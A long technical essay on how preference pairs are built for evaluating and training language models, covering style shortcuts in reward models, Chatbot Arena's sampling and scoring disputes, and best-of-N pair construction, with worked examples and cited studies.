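To test whether a new chatbot is better than the current one, a developer can show users an answer from each and ask which they prefer. This A/B comparison pairs answers by the systems that produced them, regardless of the answers' content. Developers also pair answers this way when they match a strong model's answers with a weak model's to get cheap training data, and public leaderboards do so with hundreds of models.

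An A/B test works well for its original purpose. With 1,000 votes, the new version's win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and calculating it doesn't require a Bradley-Terry model that could be misspecified. Problems arise when people reuse the votes. If a company compares each release only with the one before, its tests form a chain, and Gölz and colleagues found no upper limit on distortion for chains. The average user can end up worse off even if every release wins its test.

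A reward model trained on the votes has a different problem, because no vote compares two answers from the same system. Best-of-n sampling requires exactly that comparison. The votes do contain some indirect information about it. Let a reward model's score be w times an answer's quality, plus a bonus c if the new system wrote it. The score gap in every A/B pair is then

w × (quality gap) + c

so c acts like the intercept in a regression. The overall win rate can't separate c from w times the average quality gap. Only variation in the quality gap from pair to pair can do that.

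### An example with a style marker

In the extreme case, the quality gap is the same in every training pair. Suppose the strong model's answer is always 1 point better and always has a style marker, such as bold headings, that the weak model's answer lacks. Raters care only about quality, with a true weight of 2, so the strong answer wins 88% of the time. The reward model has one weight for quality and one for the marker, and any two weights that add up to 2 predict this win rate.

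In use, the reward model has to choose between two strong answers, one of which is 0.5 points better but lacks the marker.

| Weight on quality | Weight on marker | Gap on training pairs | Margin of the better answer in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 0 (true) | 2 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2.0 |

Gradient descent starting from zero ends at the weights in the middle row. Each training step changes the weights in proportion to the pair's feature differences. Both differences are always 1, so the two weights rise together and stop at 1 each. Raters would prefer the better answer 73% of the time, but the reward model gives it a 38% chance. More pairs from the same two models would not change this, and the reward model would look perfectly calibrated on held-out pairs.

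The gap splits evenly only if the network represents both features equally strongly. If the marker registers as a difference of 2 instead of 1, gradient descent attributes 1.6 points of the gap to the marker and only 0.4 to quality, and the margin in use falls to −1.4. Headings are probably easier for a language model to represent than whether an argument is sound, so an even split may understate the marker's share.

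Comparing the strong model's answers with each other separates the quality weight from the marker weight. If both answers have the marker and differ by 1 in quality, only a quality weight of 2 fits, and about 240 such labels are enough to estimate it with a standard error of 0.20. But if these comparisons make up only 5% of the training pairs, gradient descent corrects the split between the two weights almost 80 times more slowly than it learns their sum, so a single pass through the data may end long before the split is corrected.

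Real quality gaps vary, so ordinary A/B labels carry some information about the quality weight. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 around the average of 1, each label carries roughly a quarter as much of this information as one of those same-model labels. A reward model that judges quality imperfectly will still put some weight on the marker, because the marker helps predict which response wins in the training pairs. No amount of data from the same two systems would remove that part of the error.

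### Evidence that reward models learn the source

The source of an answer is often easy to recognize. *Style over Substance* (2026) examines preferences between descriptions of people's emotions. A simple word-frequency classifier identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The researchers then predicted the preferences from only the names of the two systems and got a weighted F-score of 65.5. A fine-tuned judge given the text scored 66.5, and one also given the audio and video scored 66.8. A predictor that used only length scored 56.1. When the researchers shuffled the system names, the name-only predictor's score fell to 47.3.

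Video benchmarks have the same weakness. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports that the identities of the two video generators predict 74.1% to 78.2% of human preferences on several benchmarks, a higher accuracy than that of VideoReward, a leading reward model. The generators differ greatly in quality. In one benchmark, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%.

These results mean that accuracy on such a benchmark can't distinguish a judge that relies on the source from one that reads the content and reaches the same verdicts. *IsoVRBench* provides more direct evidence in a separate analysis on the VBench-2.0 benchmark, which found that VideoReward gains accuracy by recognizing the generator. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a similar failure with sycophancy. A reward model trained on data where most winning responses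 were sycophantic failed to rank the better response first when that response was not sycophantic.

A reward model with this fault can still score well on a test that has the same skew. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for long answers, many preferred responses come from proprietary models and most rejected ones come from smaller models. The rejected responses are also more often short.

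The shortcut can also affect policies trained directly on the pairs. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies DPO on pairs from a single strong model and a single weak one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, formatting such as bold text and hash marks distinguished the winning answers from the losing ones. The prompt had asked for some of this formatting, but the two models did not follow that instruction equally often, so the formatting indicated which model had written an answer. The researchers link these shortcuts to unstable training and worse performance.

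For safety training, *More is Less* (2025) found that models resisted jailbreaks better after DPO on pairs of their own responses than after DPO on pairs that included responses from other sources. Using a stronger model's responses as the winners was especially harmful. The training loss fell quickly on the mixed pairs even though the models became less safe, as one would expect if the two sources are easy to tell apart. Performance on general tasks changed little, so the harm may be mostly limited to safety.

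### Evidence that such pairs can still work

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) provides the best evidence on the other side. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The larger models improved, even though fine-tuning them directly on the weak responses made them worse. The paper also proves that, for logistic regression, the difference between two weak teachers can provide a useful signal to a stronger student.

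This is consistent with the mixed results of DeltaQwen, the pairing of a large model with a small one that gave Melikidze and colleagues their best DPO average but their worst reward model. A policy may need only training away from the weak model's habits, and several useful differences can coincide with the marker. A reward model has to separate those differences, because it will score responses that have only some of them.

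A larger and more varied set of sources should help with this. In the style-marker example, a third system that is 1 point better than the strong model but never uses bold headings would produce pairs with a quality difference of 1 and a marker difference of −1. Only the true weights, 2 and 0, fit both kinds of pair, so no comparison within a single system is necessary.

The results of Melikidze and colleagues also suggest that variety helps. Their random pairs, drawn from thirty models, produced a far better reward model than DeltaQwen's pairs, which came from two. However, a judge also graded the random pairs, while DeltaQwen had no judge, so the difference can't be attributed to variety alone. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* reports that the chosen response is longer in only 55% of the pairs in the mixture used to train OLMo 2 1B. This is encouraging, because length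 made the chosen response easy to identify in the pairs from two Qwen or two Gemma models.

Comparing a variety of systems helps only if style no longer predicts which one wins. If ten strong models that all use bold headings were paired with ten weak ones that don't, style would still predict the winner, as in the example. Comparisons are more useful when each system beats some opponents and loses to others, with a mix of styles in both groups.

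Careful construction can also remove most surface differences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of responses tailored to individual users, the chosen and rejected responses have similar surface features, but the chosen ones overlap 1.6 to 1.8 times as much with what the user wanted. Reward models' preferences persisted when the researchers paraphrased the responses. This is evidence that the models weren't relying on style on this benchmark, but it doesn't show how they would behave on pairs from mismatched sources.

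### How Chatbot Arena chose its pairs

Leaderboards are the best-documented case of adaptive pair choice. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, votes, and then learns the models' names. The platform decides which two models to show. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platform chose pairs after it had collected about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

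Their rule favours the pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the uncertainty. If s is the estimated standard deviation of a pair's weighted results and n is its number of votes so far, the chance of showing the pair is proportional to

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

When two pairs have the same standard deviation, one with 100 votes is chosen about eight times as often as one with 400. The choice of pair does not depend on the result of that comparison, since a new visitor decides each result.

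Chiang and colleagues then fit Bradley-Terry scores with each vote weighted by 1/P, where P is the probability of showing that pair. The weighting matters when no set of scores fits all the win rates. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, showing {a, b} four times as often as the other pairs moved a into first place. Giving each {a, b} vote a quarter of the weight of the other votes puts b back in first place, as if the platform had shown every pair equally often.

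To test the rule, they simulated votes from scores fitted to 213,576 real ones. Estimating the table of win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 6,800 votes with random sampling and 4,400 with the adaptive rule. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3 took 17,200 and 16,400. The adaptive rule helps much less with scores because a model's score depends on all its battles, while each win rate depends only on votes for that one pair. A leaderboard that publishes only scores would therefore lose little by using simpler sampling.

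### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) heavily criticized the practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard. They argue that the platform did not follow its published rule. Between January and March 2025, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while no model from Reka exceeded 3.3%.

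Arena, as the platform is now called, replied publicly that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users. This unequal sampling need not bias the scores if the fit uses the right weights. But it makes the scores of rarely shown models less certain and gives their developers fewer user prompts to learn from.

Private testing is more serious because a provider could test many variants and publish only the best score, which would partly reflect luck. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. To demonstrate the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069.

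Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, and they do. The 17-point difference is about 1.1 standard errors and corresponds to a 52% win rate on Arena's scale. But a provider that publishes the higher of two scores this noisy would gain about 6 points on average from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about how large the gain becomes with more variants. Singh and colleagues estimate it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. Both figures come from simulations, and Arena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ in true ability. Choosing a variant that really is better does not count as distortion. Arena estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

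A rough calculation supports that scale. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest score among 50 identical variants would be about 14 points too high on average. If that variant then collected another 3,000 votes, the bias in its combined score would halve. Fresh votes remove the bias, as Arena says, but only gradually, so an early headline about a new model could easily report an inflated score.

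The disagreement over open models' share of the leaderboard's data is mostly about definitions. Arena puts the share at 40.9% and disputes a figure of 8.8%. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7% for models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's number.

Retiring models creates an error that weighting pairs can't fix. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, without notice, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

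A simulation with four models and two tasks shows how retiring a model can change a ranking when the mix of tasks shifts over time. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second, so B should win 55% of the time if the tasks are equally common. The first half of the simulated battles came mostly from the first task and the second half mostly from the second. D retired at the halfway point, so its record against B came almost entirely from the first task, and the final ranking of the four models changed. Giving the pair {B, D} more weight would only count the outdated win rate more heavily.

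Singh and colleagues also warn that retirements could split the models into groups that are never compared with each other, which would leave the groups' relative scores undefined. Their simulations show that this is possible, but a complete split seems unlikely on a platform that keeps adding models and comparing them with existing ones. Having few comparisons between old and new models is a more plausible problem.

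### The case for uniform sampling

If adaptive sampling improves score estimates so little, a platform might do better to spread its comparisons evenly. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *UNICBE* because a model's apparent strength depends on which opponents and questions it faces. The resulting biases cancel out over the full set of comparisons. When only some of the comparisons are made, Yuan and colleagues prove that completely even coverage leaves the least bias.

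They looked for such deviations among 20 language models answering questions from the AlpacaEval benchmark. With scores scaled to average 1, judging a model on a single question shifted its score by more than 0.25 on average, while judging it against a single opponent shifted it by about 0.05. In 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes, they also found 81 cycles in which model A usually beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Some of these cycles may be due to chance, since they included pairs with as few as 50 votes, for which a win rate has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

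UniCBE multiplies three factors to decide what to compare next. The first lowers the priority of pairs of models, and of model-question pairs, that have already come up. The second raises the priority of pairs of models with uncertain win rates, much as Chatbot Arena's rule does. The third favours models with few comparisons so far, which mainly helps new models. UniCBE picks the combination with the highest product.

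Yuan and colleagues tested UniCBE on 15 models and 805 questions with GPT-4o as the judge, averaging the results over 10,000 random runs. UniCBE needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. When they added a new model after every 2,000 comparisons, it needed over 50% fewer. Chatbot Arena's rule beat random sampling with GPT-4o as the judge but not with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. A hub-shaped design, which compares every model with one fixed reference, did far worse than the other methods.

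Removing the first factor hurt UniCBE the most, which supports the argument for even coverage. UniCBE beats random sampling because random draws, though uniform on average, leave some pairs and questions with too many comparisons and others with too few, while UniCBE evens them out as it goes. The test favours uniformity to some extent, because Yuan and colleagues define the correct scores as those obtained by comparing every pair on every question. Visitors to a public leaderboard write their own prompts, so it can balance opponents but not questions, and therefore can't copy the most valuable part of the method.

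### Current practice

Arena has since moved towards uniform sampling. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April 30, 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed extra sampling of new and leading models as examples of these adjustments. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (November 2026) also describes sampling weights that change as models arrive and retire. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models.

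The scoring still corrects for unequal sampling. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* announced an improved scheme on July 23, 2025, which weights battles in inverse proportion to how often they appear. This widened the confidence intervals, so more models now tie. The company, then called LMArena, also released the ranking code. Outside researchers use similar weights; *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), for example, applies them to Arena's votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until they collect enough fresh votes after release.

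Arena states that this weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities it uses. That is true for one target, which counts every pair of listed models equally, but this target depends on which models are listed. In the example with a, b and c, adding two near-copies of b would put a first instead of b, because a beats each copy 60% of the time while b only ties with them. A provider that releases several similar models can therefore change the order of other models without anyone voting differently.

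Correcting some biases requires an extra term in the ranking model. In 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-on-one chats into battles partway through. It found that votes in these battles favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers, so it added a term for this advantage to the Bradley-Terry fit. The correction is possible because the same model sometimes has the advantage and sometimes doesn't. There is no such variation in the two-system example, where the marker always comes with the better answer.

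Arena's *Product Changelog* records the July 30, 2026, launch of AutoEvals, a second use for Arena's votes. AutoEvals rank models using reward models based on millions of these votes. Because the votes cover many systems, each of which wins some battles and loses others, knowing which system wrote an answer helps much less in predicting whether it wins than it does with only two systems. But the votes still contain no comparisons between two answers from the same system. Since October 2025, Arena has even filtered out the rare battles in which a model accidentally faced itself. Those battles are useless for ranking models, but they are the only direct evidence in the data of what makes one answer better than another from the same model.

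## Building pairs from the best of several responses

A developer can build pairs from a single model's answers by having it answer each prompt N times. A judge, which may be a person, a reward model or a general language model, picks the best response as the winner. The loser is either a random one of the others (best-against-random) or the worst of them (best-against-worst). With N = 2, both methods give an ordinary random pair. With a larger N, the choice of pairs depends on the judge's labels.

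*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained a chatbot on pairs from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, all from different language models and graded by GPT-4. Each pair matched the best response with a random one of the other three, rather than the worst, to keep the data varied and make the training task harder. Researchers still use the resulting dataset, as in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on pairs of the best and worst responses.

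Some recent models are also trained on best-against-worst pairs. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese model family, each model wrote four responses per prompt, and a larger model graded most of them from 1 to 10. The developers paired the highest-graded response with the lowest, but kept the pair only if the top grade was above 6, the grades differed by at least 2, and neither response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) also paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of four candidates. Both teams used the pairs for DPO, which minimises the same pairwise loss as reward-model training.

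### The learned reward when the loser comes from a separate draw

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analysed what a reward model learns from such pairs. They assume that every response has a true quality, that there are no ties, and that the judge always recognises the best response. They start with a simplified case where the winner is the best of N responses but the loser is drawn separately. Winner and loser are then independent, so a response's learned score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers.

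Let F be a response's quality quantile, meaning the share of responses in the base distribution that are no better than it. A response wins its batch of N if the other N − 1 responses are all worse, which has probability F^(N−1). With N = 4, a response at the 99th percentile wins 97% of its batches, one at the 90th wins 73%, one at the 10th wins 0.1%, and one at the 1st wins one in a million.

If the loser is a single fresh draw from the base distribution, good responses are as likely to be drawn as bad ones. Only the frequency among winners then affects the score, which is, up to a constant,

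r = (N − 1) log F

If the loser is the worst of a separate batch of N, a response at quantile F is the worst in its batch with probability (1 − F)^(N−1). The score becomes

r = (N − 1) log(F / (1 − F))

Both formulas are continuous approximations of the ones that Pukdee and colleagues prove, and they hold when there are many possible responses and none of them is common. If G is the share of strictly worse responses, the exact scores are

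log[(F^N − G^N) / (F − G)] and log[(F^N − G^N) / ((1 − G)^N − (1 − F)^N)]

For N = 4, the approximations give these gaps:

| Step in quality | Loser is one fresh draw | Loser is the worst of a separate four |
|---|---|---|
| 1st to 10th percentile | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| 10th to 50th | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| 50th to 90th | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| 90th to 99th | 0.29 | 7.2 |

With 1,000 equally likely responses, the exact formula for a fresh draw gives 7.0 for the first step and 0.29 for the last, so the approximation is close.

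Both schemes keep the responses in the correct order, but the first compresses the top of the range. Moving from the 1st to the 10th percentile makes a response a thousand times as likely to win its batch, while moving from the 90th to the 99th makes it only a third more likely. In the second scheme, a response at the 99th percentile is also much less likely to be a loser than one at the 90th, which restores the gap at the top.

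Both formulas use only the rank of a response's true quality. The first scheme puts the 99th- and 90th-percentile responses 0.29 apart whether the difference in quality between them is large or barely noticeable. The spacing therefore depends on N and the base distribution, not on how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

The gaps are finite only because some pairs have the wrong winner. A fresh draw is better than the best of four 20% of the time, since each of the five responses is equally likely to be the best. The worst of a separate batch of four beats the best of the first batch in only 1 of 70 pairs on average.

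### Why the spacing matters

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the gaps matter because the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/τ). Suppose the starting policy is also the base distribution and τ = 1. With the first reward and N = 4, e^(r/τ) equals F³, so the trained policy produces each response exactly as often as best-of-four sampling selects it. If there are 1,000 equally likely responses, the probability of the best one rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. With the second reward, it rises to about 91%.

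The second policy is better if the judge is right about the best response, but it leaves almost no room for a mistake. Lowering τ makes the first policy more selective but widens every gap by the same factor, so the step from the 1st to the 10th percentile still counts 24 times as much as the step from the 90th to the 99th.

Compression also weakens the training signal as the policy improves. For N = 4, the first reward has a standard deviation of 3 over the whole base distribution, but only 0.09 among responses in the top tenth. The second reward has a standard deviation of 3.1 among those same top responses. In their earlier paper, Pukdee and colleagues cite recent findings that language models learn better from rewards with high variance. A policy that already writes mostly good responses would learn little from the first reward about which of them are best.

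With limited data, small gaps can also lead to ranking errors. If the error in a learned gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, a true gap of 0.29 is reversed about 28% of the time, while a gap of 7.2 almost never is. By the two-standard-error rule, establishing the order of two responses with a gap of 0.29 takes about 200 labels on that pair alone.

A limited model can make the same mistake with any amount of data. Suppose a reward model uses fluency to tell terrible responses from poor ones, and fluency accounts for the whole 6.9-point step at the bottom. If the model overestimates the fluency of the 90th-percentile response by a twentieth of that step, the response's score rises by 0.35, which puts it above the 99th-percentile response. The same error would not change the order of two responses 7.2 points apart.

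### When both responses come from the same batch

In practice, the winner and loser come from the same N responses, so if the judge is reliable, the winner is always the better of the two and the win probability in the data is 1 for every pair. The Bradley-Terry model can't produce a probability of 1 from finite scores, so it doesn't fit the data exactly and, as with RankNet's hard targets, the data put no limit on the gaps between scores.

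Pukdee and colleagues prove that the closed-form rewards still describe the limit of large N. If the scores are bounded and the class of score functions is convex, the average squared difference between the practical and independent gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-against-random pairs, and it shrinks exponentially as N grows for best-against-worst pairs.

The theorems are of little use at N = 4 because the constants are enormous. If scores range from −5 to 5, the best-against-random constant in the proof is at least 3.5 million, while the squared difference cannot exceed 400, so the bound is uninformative until N is in the thousands. The exponential rate for best-against-worst depends on how often the base distribution produces the single best and worst responses, and is very slow if both are rare. At ordinary values of N, the formulas can indicate what kind of distortion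 to expect but not how large it will be.

The pair distribution is easier to calculate. In the same continuous approximation, a best-against-random pair whose better response is at quantile F appears N × F^(N−2) / 2 times as often as it would among random pairs. For best-against-worst, the factor is N(N − 1)/2 × D^(N−2), where D is the difference between the two quantiles. For N = 4, this gives:

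| Percentiles of the pair | Best-against-random, relative to random pairs | Best-against-worst, relative to random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 99th and 1st | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 99th and 90th | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 55th and 45th | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 10th and 1st | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Best-against-worst pairs rarely compare responses of similar quality anywhere in the range. Both responses in a pair are in the top tenth only if all four in the batch are, which happens once in 10,000 batches. With best-against-random pairs, this happens 1.9% of the time, almost double the 1% for random pairs.

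For ranking good responses, the closed-form rewards therefore favour best-against-worst pairs, which give a larger target gap at the top, while the pair frequencies favour best-against-random pairs. Best-against-random makes about 40 times as many comparisons between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which gives those comparisons more weight if the model is misspecified. LLM-jp-4's requirement that grades differ by at least 2 further reduces the number of close comparisons.

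### Best-against-random or best-against-worst?

In the available experiments, best-against-worst pairs work better, mostly when labels are few or unreliable. Pukdee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer UltraFeedback prompts and treated the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, as the truth. They trained a linear reward head on the frozen Llama model. Best-against-worst pairs gave higher accuracy with small datasets, but the two recipes did about equally well with large ones.

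The judge in that experiment was right by definition, but Pace and colleagues tested the more realistic case of an imperfect judge. They trained a judge on half of the human comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries, and it agreed with held-out human labels 72.5% of the time. The judge then chose pairs from a new set of summaries for each post, typically 64 summaries per set. They trained a reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and the human comparisons. They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 summaries, and a separate model compared that pick with a single ordinary summary.

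| Pairs added to half of the human data | Agreement with held-out human labels | Win rate of the chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Random pairs | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best-against-random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best-against-worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Best-against-random pairs lowered agreement with human labels but still improved the chosen summaries. The human labels compare summaries from other models, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of how well a reward model ranks the current model's output. The win rates come from 1,000 posts and have standard errors of about one percentage point, so the lead of best-against-worst pairs is probably real.

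That lead is probably due to fewer label errors. A moderately accurate judge will often misorder two similar summaries, but seldom the best and worst of 64. Pace and colleagues prove that if the judge's win probabilities are never off by more than ε, the label on a best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε in the limit of many sampled responses. The proof also requires some responses to be so much better than others that people always prefer them.

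A large batch could break the first assumption by including strange responses that the judge badly overrates. Pace and colleagues looked for a resulting decline in performance and found none up to N = 64. Label accuracy and the reward model both improved as N grew.

### How many responses to draw

Increasing N is useful even with a perfect judge, because the target gaps grow roughly in proportion to N. When the loser is a fresh draw, the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is 0.29 at N = 4 and 1.43 at N = 16. Establishing the order of responses at those two percentiles from direct comparisons therefore takes about 200 labels at N = 4 but only about 13 at N = 16.

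The drawback is lower connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the differences that matter in use. As N grows, the winner is almost always one of the very best responses. If losers are fresh draws, the comparison graph becomes a star with the best response at its centre. If losers are the worst of a separate batch, nearly all comparisons are between the best response and the worst, and the data contain almost nothing about the order of those in between.

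Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy for the scheme with a fresh draw:

accuracy ≥ (share of target pairs with a large enough gap) − constant × C / (N² × k² × connectivity)

Here C measures how flexible the model is relative to the number of labels, and k sets how large a gap must be to count. If N doubles and connectivity stays the same, the second term falls to a quarter. If connectivity drops by more than three quarters when N doubles, the term grows. With many labels C is small, so increasing N brings little improvement.

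This result describes the trade-off better than it determines the best N, because the bound requires a range of scores wide enough to contain the target reward, and both that range and the factors hidden inside C grow with N. Pukdee and colleagues also describe connectivity as exponentially small in N, but their theorem shows only that it cannot fall faster than exponentially. The theorem's upper limit on connectivity includes a term that doesn't shrink with N, which makes sense because a star still links every response to the centre. In their experiments, connectivity did fall as N grew, both on synthetic data and on UltraFeedback.

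The synthetic experiment used 16 items, drew each loser afresh, and measured accuracy on uniformly drawn pairs. With few labels, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

Label noise probably explains some of this pattern. A newly sampled response beats the best of two about a third of the time but the best of eight only a ninth of the time, so the labels at N = 2 are much noisier. A large dataset averages out that noise, but it can't easily make up for comparisons that rarely occur.

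On UltraFeedback, where both responses came from the same batch, a larger N again helped with small datasets. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs at N = 2. With more pairs, the smaller N matched the larger N's accuracy but never exceeded it. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs do not cover all responses evenly. Shared features may also have helped, since a linear head can apply what it learns from extreme pairs to the responses in between. The broad pattern was the same with three other language models, although results for small datasets varied more.

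From these results, Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce. When labels are cheap, they recommend a smaller N and spending the savings on more pairs. Whether this works depends on what counts as a label:

| Dataset | Responses to generate | Pairwise judgements to find the winners |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 pairs at N = 2 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 2,048 pairs at N = 16 | 32,768 | 30,720 |

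The paper says that finding the best of N responses takes log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With 16 responses, the four rounds take 15 comparisons, and finding the worst as well brings the total to 22. The larger N therefore saves labels only if a rater can pick the best of 16 at a glance, as may be possible with images. For long answers that raters must compare two at a time, the dataset with N = 2 takes less work by both measures.

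Extreme pairs may also be a poor choice for DPO. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train four language models on pairs made from the best and worst of N responses, and increased N from 5 to 200. Performance on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fluctuated or declined for three models and rose slightly before falling for the fourth.

Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 responses per prompt and tried winners and losers from different parts of the reward distribution. Training worked best with losers about two standard deviations below the mean reward and winners at least two above it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing a winner two standard deviations above the mean with a loser two below it gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about three points above the usual recipe. When the loser was instead one standard deviation above the mean, the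 win rate was only 34.6%. Pairs of the highest- and lowest-reward responses had the lowest training loss of the six combinations with a recorded loss, which suggests that these pairs were too easy.

Their practical recipe takes the best of all N responses as the winner and the worst of a random five as the loser. Under a normal distribution, the worst of five averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it roughly approximates the best position they found for the loser. Even so, performance with this recipe improved as N grew, up to a point.

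### Changing the pool of responses

A developer can also change the base distribution, for example by sampling from a different model or filtering the responses before forming pairs. Pukdee and colleagues recommend increasing the share of responses that fall between the two kinds the reward model must tell apart. They call this share the "between mass" and argue that a larger one widens the target gap.

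They tested this on three tasks, using best-against-random pairs with N = 4 and only 512 pairs per dataset. For each prompt, they picked a band covering 30% of the responses by score, such as the lowest 30% or the middle 30%. To thin out a band, they rejected 80% of the responses inside it, and to boost one, they rejected 80% of those outside it. Boosting raised a band's share of the pool to about 68%, and thinning lowered it to about 8%.

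| Task | Pairs to order correctly | Changes that raised accuracy | Changes that lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Harmful and acceptable responses | Boosting the lowest scores | Boosting the highest scores; thinning low scores |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct solutions and convincing wrong ones | Thinning the middle scores | Boosting the highest scores |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | Responses across the middle and upper range | Thinning the middle-to-high scores | Boosting the middle-to-high scores |

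For safety, Pukdee and colleagues conclude that the pool should contain plenty of mediocre responses, flawed but not obviously dangerous. For mathematics, it should contain nearly correct solutions, so the model generating them should be neither too weak nor almost perfect. For general tasks, they advise spreading responses across the middle and upper range of quality.

The mathematics result needs the most interpretation. The language model was already strong, and most of its responses scored around 25, close to the average for correct solutions in the test. Wrong solutions averaged about 15, so boosting the highest scores moved the pool further from the test's comparisons between correct and wrong solutions. The scoring model was also a poor judge of mathematics. Its scores for correct and wrong solutions overlapped heavily, so the test included only pairs in which the correct solution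 scored at least 2 points higher.

The results support choosing a pool to suit the task, but wider gaps don't seem to explain why this helps. When the loser is a fresh draw, the gap depends on the ratio of the two quantiles, and changing the pool changes both. Boosting the lowest 30% gave the best safety result, even though it leaves the gaps within that band unchanged and shrinks all the others. Accuracy fell on all three tasks when the highest 30% was boosted, although this widens some gaps and shrinks none.

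Coverage is a better explanation. Suppose a safety model has to separate responses at the 10th and 40th percentiles of the original pool. Boosting the lowest scores cuts the target gap from 4.2 to 3.5, but it raises the share of responses between those two points from 30% to 50% and makes direct comparisons of the two about 3.4 times as common. Boosting the highest scores leaves the gap at 4.2 but makes those comparisons about 23 times rarer, so a set of only 512 pairs would rarely include one.

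A developer should therefore check that the pool contains enough responses on both sides of the distinction that matters, and that the recipe pairs them. This requires scoring a sample first, because changes to the pool don't always have the expected effect. *CantoneseLLM v2* generated some candidates with an extra instruction to be verbose. Its judge scored these lower on average than the ones written without it, 3.53 against 3.78 for the larger model and 2.79 against 3.25 for the smaller.

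## Errors at the top and bottom of the quality range

Pairing the best of several responses with the worst produces few comparisons between two excellent responses or between two poor ones. A reward model trained on such pairs might reliably separate good responses from bad ones but rank responses poorly within each group. Reward models do make more mistakes when both responses are good, but the published evidence doesn't show how much of this comes from the choice of pairs. Raters also disagree more when two responses are close in quality, and pairs with a large gap stop changing the model once it orders them confidently.

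### Too few pairs, or pairs that are too close?

The most direct evidence is from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from an early language model, 52,000 of responses selected by best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 22,000 of responses from later models trained with reinforcement learning. A reward model trained on all this data ordered 74% of held-out pairs correctly for the early model, 70% for best-of-n and 67% for the later models. Accuracy also fell as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a test pair had to exceed.

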